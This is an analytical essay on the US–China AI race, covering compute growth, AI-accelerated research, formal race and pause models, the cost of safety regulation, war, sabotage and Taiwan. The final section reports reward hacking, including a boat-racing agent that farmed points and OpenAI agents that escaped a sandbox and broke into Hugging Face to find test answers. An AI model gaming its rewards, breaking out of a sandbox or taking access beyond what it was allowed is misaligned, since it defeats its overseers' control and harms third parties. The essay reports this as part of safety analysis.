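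The first half of this argument is more convincing, since American companies now have both the best models and the most chips. The second half assumes that China's general industrial strength will carry over to chipmaking. Most Chinese industries can buy or build the machines they need, but leading chip factories depend on a few foreign suppliers. CXMT is a partial counterexample, since its high-bandwidth memory output is projected to grow twentyfold in about three years. This suggests that Chinese output can rise very quickly once a firm has a working process and enough equipment.

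China would be competing with America's partners as well as the United States, so it would have to outbuild TSMC, the Korean memory makers, and the equipment firms of Japan and the Netherlands. Epoch AI reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories through 2030. But many of the plants on the American side are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a war in the region could remove much of that advantage.

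A late intelligence explosion might still run on software. In the 2020 LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo expected progress to be more sudden if transformative AI arrived late. A long delay would suggest that the field had been missing some insight, and by the time somebody found it, a lot of hardware would be ready to use. The advantage would then go to a country with the insight and a large stock of chips, and the ability to build factories quickly would matter much less. Nobody knows which kind of delay to expect, but Forethought's view seems more likely if progress slows gradually because each step takes more resources, and Kokotajlo's if progress stalls and then restarts.

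### How long parity in compute would take

A simple calculation shows how much depends on growth rates. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose American developers have 5 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and the Chinese stock grows 20% a year faster in relative terms. The ratio then shrinks by a factor of 1.2 each year. After t years it is 5/1.2ᵗ, which reaches 1 when

t = ln 5 / ln 1.2 ≈ 8.8 years.

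If the ratio at the start is 5 and the Chinese stock grows 40% a year faster, parity comes after ln 5 / ln 1.4 ≈ 4.8 years. If it grows only 20% a year faster, parity takes 8.8 years. A larger starting gap lengthens the wait less than proportionally. With a ratio of 8, the waits become 6.2 and 11.4 years.

But it is hard for China's stock to grow faster than the American stock when the American stock is growing quickly. Suppose the American stock doubles in a year, from 5 units to 10. For the ratio to shrink by a factor of 1.2, the Chinese stock has to grow from 1 unit to 2.4, which means China adds 1.4 units while the United States adds 5, or 28% as much. For the 40% case, China would have to add 36% as much. If it added less than 20% as much, the ratio would grow.

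Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. This is only a rough comparison of the two countries, because Nvidia has customers elsewhere, Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Chinese companies also use chips from abroad and from Huawei's Chinese competitors. Still, 4% is so far below 20% that the ratio is probably moving in America's favour now, unless Chinese companies get most of their new compute from abroad.

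The Europe 2031 forecast described earlier is better for China. It gives China 15% of the world's compute in 2031 and leaves about 69% for the United States, or 4.6 times as much. Since 2022, the United States has added about seven times as much compute as China. These figures come from different counts, so the comparison is rough, but it implies that China's stock would grow about 9% a year faster than the US stock. At that rate, China would reach parity in the late 2040s. To catch up even this slowly, China would probably need something like Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei, or continued access to foreign chips.

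### Why equal compute would not mean equal AI

China could reach parity in H100 equivalents and still have less usable compute. An H100 equivalent measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in theory, but how much a developer gets in practice depends on software, and Huawei's is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. This disadvantage may shrink as more Chinese developers use Ascend chips, because their use exposes problems that Huawei can fix.

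How developers use their compute also matters. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026) summarises what an American group learned from visiting 14 Chinese AI organisations that year. More than half of China's compute was serving users of chatbots and business products, which left less for research. If the two countries had equal compute but China used a larger share of it to serve customers, American developers could still run more experiments.

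Better algorithms could instead bring parity in AI before parity in compute. The visitors estimated that China had only an eighth of America's deployable compute, yet its models were just six to eight months behind. The usual relationship between compute and performance would imply a lag of more than two years. They concluded that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much out of each unit of compute as that relationship predicts. Some of this surplus probably comes from distillation, which the calculation can't separate from better engineering. China also couldn't count on keeping an efficiency advantage, since American developers can read its papers and adopt the same methods.

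Compute may also matter more for future models than for past ones. Developers train agents by having them repeatedly attempt tasks in real or simulated software environments. As the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), this could use more and more compute, so a company that saves on the initial training still needs a lot of chips.

### Whether resources or ideas decide

Kokotajlo and another LessWrong member argued about this in 2020. Kokotajlo thought building AI would become more like building a big airport or dam than like inventing something. He expected resources to be the main constraint, and new algorithms from the United States to reach China in less than a year on average. He also worried that conditions in the United States could get worse and reduce its advantage.

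The other member thought that better algorithms mattered at least as much as resources. This member argued that governments and giant organisations can carry out one big plan but are bad at letting many people try clever ideas and quickly adopting the ones that work. China had about four times as many people as the United States, but that wasn't a decisive advantage. It produced breakthrough research much less often and didn't seem to be catching up even as it grew richer. The member admitted that the argument rested mostly on intuition and that data could change it.

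Kokotajlo was right that AI would need enormous resources, but so far this has helped the United States. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Chinese state funds narrow the gap, but the estimated $184 billion they put into AI firms was spread over 2000 to 2023. The need for resources favours China only if it has the ones required, and so far it has lacked chips.

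Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast ideas spread has held up well. Qi cites Epoch AI's finding that the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Ideas probably spread in less time than that, because a developer that learns of a new method still has to train a model with it.

Ideas now also spread from China. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, a method that cuts by 93% the working memory a model needs to process text. Huxiu reports that the method spread through the whole industry within a year. Qi adds that American companies have been adopting Chinese advances in efficiency, and that some OpenAI and Google models now compete on cost as well as ability.

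China has been catching up in AI research, despite earlier claims that it wasn't. Its share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the American share fell from 64 to 46, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. If both trends had continued, China would have passed the United States in 2025. But citations are only a rough guide to which ideas matter, and companies keep some of their best ideas secret. China also looks less influential when measured by patents. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, but American patents attract more than half of all citations from later patents.

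In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people often mistake China's resources for useful capabilities and its ambitions for achievements. This is a good reason not to infer a Chinese lead in 2027 from counts of patents or power stations, but it is a weaker objection to forecasts for 2045, because resources can become capabilities over twenty years.

Talent could also shift slowly. If more of the Chinese-educated researchers in the United States went home, or if fewer left China, China would have more researchers and the United States fewer. A change in immigration policy or working conditions could start or stop such a shift. But the number of good human researchers will matter less as AI does more of the research.

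Ideas would spread more slowly if companies made them harder to copy, and American companies have begun to do so. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models from about 24,000 accounts linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic has since made it harder to collect Claude's outputs this way, according to Qi, who also notes that the Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details. The early spread of ideas that Kokotajlo relied on happened largely because researchers published their methods. If the most valuable methods stay inside companies, those that are behind may catch up less in the same number of years.

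### When AI speeds up AI research

A longer wait could also widen the American lead, if the best models help their developers build the next ones. The clearest evidence that this may be happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The research group spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing its staff. It found that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

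METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than working alone. This supports the LessWrong member's view that resources weren't everything. But AI assistants need chips, so a company short of compute can't simply copy Anthropic's way of working.

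The result is uncertain because the index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

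Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. One person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, since others may still be waiting for an experiment to finish.

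Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up might give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, the methods that matter most now are also among the slowest to spread.

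When the leader speeds up, its lead in months doesn't necessarily grow. Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind when the American leader doubles its rate of progress. The Chinese developer will take seven months to reach the level the leader had then. If it also doubles its rate at that point, it will stay seven months behind, though the gap in ability will be larger because each month now brings twice as much progress. If it never speeds up, it will be 9.5 months behind after one year and 15.5 months behind after two. So the lead in months grows only if Chinese developers get less help than American ones did from models of the same ability. They might, because they have fewer chips to run the models on.

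Chinese developers are trying to use AI in the same way. MiniMax says its M2.7 model handles 30 to 50% of the workflow of one of its research teams, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. In one experiment, the model spent more than 100 rounds changing code, testing the result and deciding whether to keep the change, and its performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%. But even if AI did its share of a fixed set of tasks instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the work would go only 1.4 times as fast with AI doing 30% of it, and twice as fast with AI doing half. MiniMax's figures are compatible with a useful speed-up for one team, but they don't establish how fast its models are improving.

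Other Chinese plans are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage path towards self-improving AI, with no timetable. Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes both plans and quotes the researcher Erich Grunewald, who says limited compute still holds Chinese developers back despite their skill at using scarce hardware.

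No outside group seems to have had METR's kind of access to a Chinese developer, so a similar acceleration there could have gone unnoticed. Kimi K3's score in July was on the existing trend for Chinese models, which gives no sign of acceleration. But public models alone wouldn't have been enough to establish Anthropic's acceleration either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that without the unreleased models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and otherwise kept to its old pace.

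Some observers already expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Qi thinks American companies may be reducing the flow of knowledge to their competitors just as they get more use from their own models, but says there isn't yet enough evidence that this has created a lasting difference in speed.

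The same acceleration also affects how long the wait will be. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that assessment. thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away. If that is even roughly right, the transition will begin years before Huawei's first folded AI chip, and China's plans for the 2030s will have little influence on who reaches it first. If the acceleration fades, the wait will probably be longer, giving Chinese chipmakers more time to catch up.

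## How the size of the lead affects haste and the risk of war

The leading developer has to decide how long to spend making a model safe before building a stronger one. Whether that developer is American or Chinese, the time it can take depends partly on how close its nearest rival is. Much of the danger may therefore depend on the size of the lead, and who holds it may matter less.

### A race between two teams

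*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

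Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. The follower therefore gives up when

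s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff slightly below the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it can get by giving up. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

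The formula gives the safest of several stable outcomes. If the follower is more reckless from the start, the leader has to cut safety too, and both can settle at a lower level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach a stable point by reducing their safety a little at a time. If both started out careful, they would stop at Δ/e.

They also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formula for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

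| Number of teams | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams add risk because the best two are then likely to be closer together.

The formula does not include which country leads, so a Chinese lead of 0.2 is as dangerous as an American lead of 0.2 if the follower's enmity is the same. Location can still change the danger by changing the lead or the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. So if an American company leads, the relevant enmity is how much the Chinese side would mind an American victory, and vice versa.

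The model leaves out differences in how well two countries turn precautions into safety, as do other race models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats the United States and China as identical players that learn about safety at the same rate. Such models can show why a close race is dangerous but not which country would be the safer winner.

### How long a leader could stop

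Armstrong and colleagues treat the lead as a fixed quantity, but real followers learn from leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to absorb, so it slows down as it approaches. It catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months,

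where δ is the share of the remaining gap that absorbed ideas close each month, and u is the ratio of absorbed progress to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that absorbed nothing would take exactly as long to catch up as it was behind. Gan borrows a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For both to be true, the follower has to get about 80% of its progress from the leader. That 80% follows from the two assumed times and isn't a measurement of China.

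How long a leader could pause depends partly on which country is following. An unknown share of China's progress comes from American methods and model outputs, so an American leader could probably pause for longer than its measured lead before China caught up. If China led, the United States might have at least as much compute as China and a strong research base of its own. Gan calculates that a follower with the leader's compute would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. It needs less than six months because compute keeps growing, so it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage. On these numbers, a six-month Chinese lead would give little more than a third as much time as a six-month American one, as long as the United States kept up in compute.

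In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, but 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research. This assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the first one completes the transition. If both countries pause for two years, the probability is 7% with that assumption and 79% without it.

Slowing down can also backfire. A monthly cap on risk would slow the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. A follower that is still racing could catch up then, with models that are very capable but less safe. In Gan's calculations, such a cap lowers the risk from the leader's own models but raises the risk to the world.

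### Followers that keep racing

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a follower that gives up is harmless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. When the two are nearly level, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful. When the gap is wide, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower races because it still sees a small chance of overtaking. If both governments fear a loss of control enough, both pause, whatever the gap. A wide lead therefore makes the leader more careful, but not necessarily the follower.

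Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the best model gets ahead of safety research. In the restrained pattern they study, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. The company behind keeps racing until it draws level. If the danger is low, this restraint can't last and both companies race. If the danger is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each company expects the other to do. If the danger is high, constant racing is no longer stable. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that maximise profit, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

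The two models give different results on whether having less information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, ignorance lowers the risk from 67% to 50%, because no team can see that it is in a close race. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build up a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their level of safety once, while companies in the newer one keep responding to each other. Repeated responses fit a rivalry that lasts for years, but a single choice might fit an intelligence explosion that was over in a few weeks, when a government would have time for only one decision.

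There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could take a safe step or an unsafe step that was 1.5 times as long and paid more, but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind seemed to choose the unsafe step more often, but the effect was borderline. It was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers looked for it only after their planned hypotheses had failed. Players were also more likely to take a risk just after their opponent took one, and this predicted their choices better than whether they were behind.

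The participants weren't running governments, and the risks each took affected only themselves, whereas an AI disaster would harm both sides. So the experiment is weak evidence of how Beijing or Washington would behave. But if the result carried over, visible caution by the leading side might make its rival more careful too, and the size of the lead would matter less than the models imply.

### Whether an American lead would be wider

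One argument for racing is that a big enough lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead for extra safety work. The corresponding worry is that China would lead only narrowly and have no time to spare.

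This argument has some merit, since China is behind and would have to overtake the United States, and the margin is zero when the lead changes hands. In the earlier illustration of compute growth, China's stock grows 20% a year faster than America's. Two years after drawing level, China would have only 1.44 times as much compute as the United States. But the American lead would have been just as small two years before the crossing. American developers just before the crossing would therefore be under about as much pressure as Chinese developers just after it.

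So a long wait could be dangerous even if China never takes the lead, because it brings the two countries close together. A very long wait could separate them again. At the same growth rates, China would need almost nine years after drawing level to build a fivefold lead. A sudden Chinese breakthrough could also create a wide lead without a long period of near-equality.

Public comparisons now put the American lead over China at roughly three to eight months, which isn't clearly wide. An American company's closest competitor may be another American company, so the lead over China isn't the first one it has to worry about.

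Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this domestic rivalry. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a common rule set the share of compute that each company spends on research at the level best for all three together, the transition would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from the AI Futures Project, so the interesting result is how much the common rule changes them. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

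An American lead over China would therefore provide extra time only if the leading American companies slowed down together. The same would be true of a Chinese lead, since Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also compete with one another. Either government might be able to make its companies slow down, but neither has shown that it can.

### What safety rules cost

Many opponents of AI regulation in the United States say it would hand China the lead. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate how much regulation would reduce the US lead in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at the main state bills and a federal proposal, which mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report the results.

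Testing is the easiest part to price. Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumed a company such as OpenAI would spend $25 million on the same work. Alexander estimated that training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies thought staff time, complexity and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%. Alexander added perhaps another 1% for rules that campaigners might want next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. If the total were 2%, an American model that could have been ten times as big as China's best would be about 9.8 times as big.

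The arithmetic is right, since 10/1.02 is 9.8. Alexander also assumes that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If equal percentage changes in compute are worth equal amounts of time, a 2% cost shortens the lead by three to six days.

Some of the inputs look too favourable to the United States. The compute figures given earlier suggest a ratio of about seven, not ten, and the measured lead in models is well under a year. Correcting these makes little difference, because with seven times the compute and a lead of three to eight months, the same 2% takes one to three days. The assumed training budget might also be far too high, but if training cost $2.5 billion, testing would still add only 1%.

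A bigger problem is that a share of the training budget is a poor measure of delay. If a rule made companies wait a month before using each new model, the wait would take up a third of a three-month lead, or an eighth of an eight-month one, however much compute they had. Each later model would bring another month's wait. The bills Alexander considered don't impose such a wait, and a delay that applied only to public release would use up less of the lead, because the company could still use the model for research.

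Alexander makes a good case that modest safety rules would use up little of the American lead. The estimate doesn't cover the pause of several months during an intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner had in mind, which would use up most of the present lead. Alexander also argues that some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead. Better security would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal a model, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Alexander thinks selling advanced chips to China would shrink the American lead far more than any of these rules.

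### Whether the leader would slow down

A country with enough of a lead to slow down might still choose not to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Later that month Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

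The American government has given less sign of wanting to slow down. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government that treats safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has talked about dominance and shown little concern about whether a superintelligent AI would do what its makers intended. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

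China has no comparable record because its developers haven't led. A leading Chinese developer might slow down more or less readily than an American one. Chinese developers' behaviour while behind is weak evidence of how they would act in the lead, since a company that is behind has less time to spare.

The best reason to expect any leader in AI development to slow down is self-interest, since a disaster would also destroy what it hoped to gain. But a government that thought the chance of losing control of AI was negligible would see no reason to give up any of its lead, however wide.

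### Whether China is racing

In all these models, the follower wants to win, but Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China's public actions look like an attempt to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

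Alexander describes China's approach as "fast follow", in which its leaders accept being a year or two behind in models while they build up their own chip industry. They hope to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the Americans do. This would be a strange plan if they expected superintelligence soon, because a lead of a year or two could then be decisive.

Some heads of Chinese companies do talk about superintelligence. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards it, with investments of more than $53 billion, according to an American Enterprise Institute commentary cited by Roussel and colleagues. Z.ai's self-training system and the five-stage plan from ByteDance and others, described earlier, suggest the same ambition. Alexander says that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, but makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head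 of DeepSeek.

These statements show that several important Chinese developers want to build very powerful AI, but not that the government has decided to beat the United States to it. Alibaba's spending on data centres also supports its ordinary cloud business. Beijing's block on Nvidia's H200 chips was a reasonable way to protect Chinese chipmakers over ten years, but a poor way to win a two-year race.

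By the same test, the American government isn't racing consistently either, since it was willing to sell those chips. But its leaders talk about a race much more, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. American companies are clearly moving as fast as they can, at least to beat each other.

If Chinese leaders don't expect the winner to dominate them, their enmity, as the race model defines it, is low, and even a modest American lead leaves plenty of room for safety. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could change this by convincing China that it has to compete. The model also implies that a Chinese developer in the lead would have less room to be careful than an American one with the same margin, because the United States, if its rhetoric is a guide, would mind losing a great deal. This extra danger would come from the American reaction, whatever the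 Chinese developer's own habits.

### Fear of a shifting balance

A lead large enough to let its holder slow down might also frighten the other side. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because racing raises the risk of both a great-power war and a loss of control. If winning would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the side that was behind would have a strong reason to use force before that happened. Rendall and colleagues make a similar case and note that states have gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger.

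The balance of power could also be hard to judge. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capability, and tests of that capability are often inaccurate. One side might also have secretly broken into the other's military networks. Both sides could then enter a war expecting to win. Automation adds to the danger if it leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, especially if they use AI in decisions about nuclear weapons.

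Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster AI development is more dangerous. Both contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a close race gives both sides good reasons to keep secrets.

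### Nuclear weapons and preventive attack

The political scientist James Fearon gives the strongest reason in the collection to doubt that an AI lead would let one power dominate another. He argues that a country with secure nuclear weapons can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army, and AI is unlikely to change that. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Even enormous economic growth wouldn't let the United States or China safely conquer the other.

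To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one the rival launched. To destroy them all, it would need to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store, and then rely on thousands of steps that nobody could test together in advance. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons on the seabed. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb that the rival smuggled in.

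Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent. They compare the attempt to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no useful way to discuss policy, so it is better to ask what AI would find difficult. Fearon's case is strong for AI that is only somewhat better than people at military planning, but less certain for the far more capable systems that worry Rendall and colleagues. It also doesn't address an AI that escapes its own side's control.

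If leaders accepted Fearon's argument, they would be less afraid of being second. Their enmity would fall, and the country in the lead could take more safety precautions. But Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher whose essay appears in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government could attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

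According to Mueller, such a war requires a government both to want to use force and to decide that an attack is worth the risk. A wide lead makes the follower more likely to want to use force, and it might also tempt the leader to attack to protect its advantage. The second condition is harder to meet, because both countries have nuclear weapons and a strike on data centres might not end a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues add that many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it. That could change quickly if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way in the other country.

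When the lead is narrow, neither side has as much reason to fear immediate domination, but small advances could change which side looks stronger. Leaders might then worry about the next few months even if they were comfortable with the present balance.

The risk of war could depend on which side is ahead. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so a smaller lead by its rival might be enough to make its leaders fear a first strike. If the United States were behind, it would have more nonviolent ways to slow its rival, because American rules cover chips, chipmaking machines and data centres in many countries. China has less control over what American developers need, so a wide American lead might leave Beijing with fewer alternatives to accepting it or using force.

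### Sabotage

Sabotage is more plausible than open war because it can be small, cheap and hard to trace. The possible methods Mueller lists include cyberattacks, damaging power supplies, and corrupting or assassinating researchers. Some writers, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, have suggested that the threat of attacks on data centres could restrain both countries, because neither would try for a decisive lead if it expected the other to wreck the attempt.

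For this to work, the follower has to notice the attempt in time and be able to stop it. Both are easier when the lead is narrow, since the follower understands the technology and has longer to act. If the leader is far ahead and keeps its best models private, the follower may find out too late. An attack on one site may also achieve little if the developer has copies of its model and spare chips elsewhere.

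Mueller describes a related problem for the defender. Companies can protect data centres, but an AI industry has many weak points, and guarding most of them is of little use if an attacker can choose one that is unguarded. Threatening to retaliate works poorly when nobody can prove who was responsible. Some attacks also cost so little that a government might try them even with a small chance of success.

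A leader that expected sabotage might spend part of its lead on security, which would also make its models harder to steal, or it might hurry to finish before the next attack. *Against Racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that racing encourages secrecy. Fear of sabotage would give both sides another reason to be secretive, making it harder for either government to tell whether the other was slowing down.

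### Taiwan

Competition over AI is more likely to worsen the dispute over Taiwan than any other existing dispute. China claims the island, and American AI developers depend on its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Mueller adds that even if a war over Taiwan began for other reasons, China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it.

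Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if its army is weaker. If both governments came to believe that Taiwan's factories would decide who led in AI, both would care more and might accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

A wide American lead that depended on Taiwanese chips would give Beijing a reason to interrupt the supply. Chinese developers already have little legal access to TSMC's best processors, so an interruption would set back their AI work less than the Americans'. But the rest of China's economy is more exposed to a chip shortage than America's, and a war would do both countries far more damage than the loss of chips.

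Processors already in American data centres would keep running if Taiwan's chip factories stopped. If an intelligence explosion ran on existing machines and lasted a few months, an attack on Taiwan would come too late to prevent it. The factories would matter much more in a slower transition that needed new hardware every year.

A long wait would weaken some reasons for restraint and some reasons to fight. If China could make its own advanced chips, it would lose less by stopping production in Taiwan. If American developers could get enough chips from Arizona, an attack on Taiwan would slow them less, and Washington would have less economic reason to defend the island. The danger might be greatest if China became self-sufficient while the United States still depended on Taiwan.

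AI could also affect the course of a war over the island. Chinese missiles already threaten American forces in the western Pacific, and Fearon notes that better targeting could help China disable those forces at the start of an attack. An early Chinese lead in military AI might matter here even though it wouldn't let China defeat the United States itself. Fearon guesses that the technology would favour the defender once both sides had it, because an invading force has to cross open ground or water where better sensors can find it. A would-be attacker with a temporary lead would then have a reason to strike before the defender caught up.

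## How China and the United States handle the risk of losing control

The race models in the previous section reduce a developer's safety to one number. In practice, safety depends on many things, such as what a company tests and whether employees can talk about problems they see. China and the United States differ on many of these. Their AI models differ less, because developers in both countries train them in similar ways and run into similar faults.

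The most important of these faults is reward hacking. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can learn to raise the score developers give it in training without doing the task. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* retells the best-known example. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it outscored human players without finishing the race by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets repeatedly.

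In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the security test they were taking, according to thezvi's *AI #178*. OpenAI treated this mainly as a failure of its sandbox and supervision. thezvi thinks the sandbox matters less than the training, which produced models that will break rules to complete even a trivial task.

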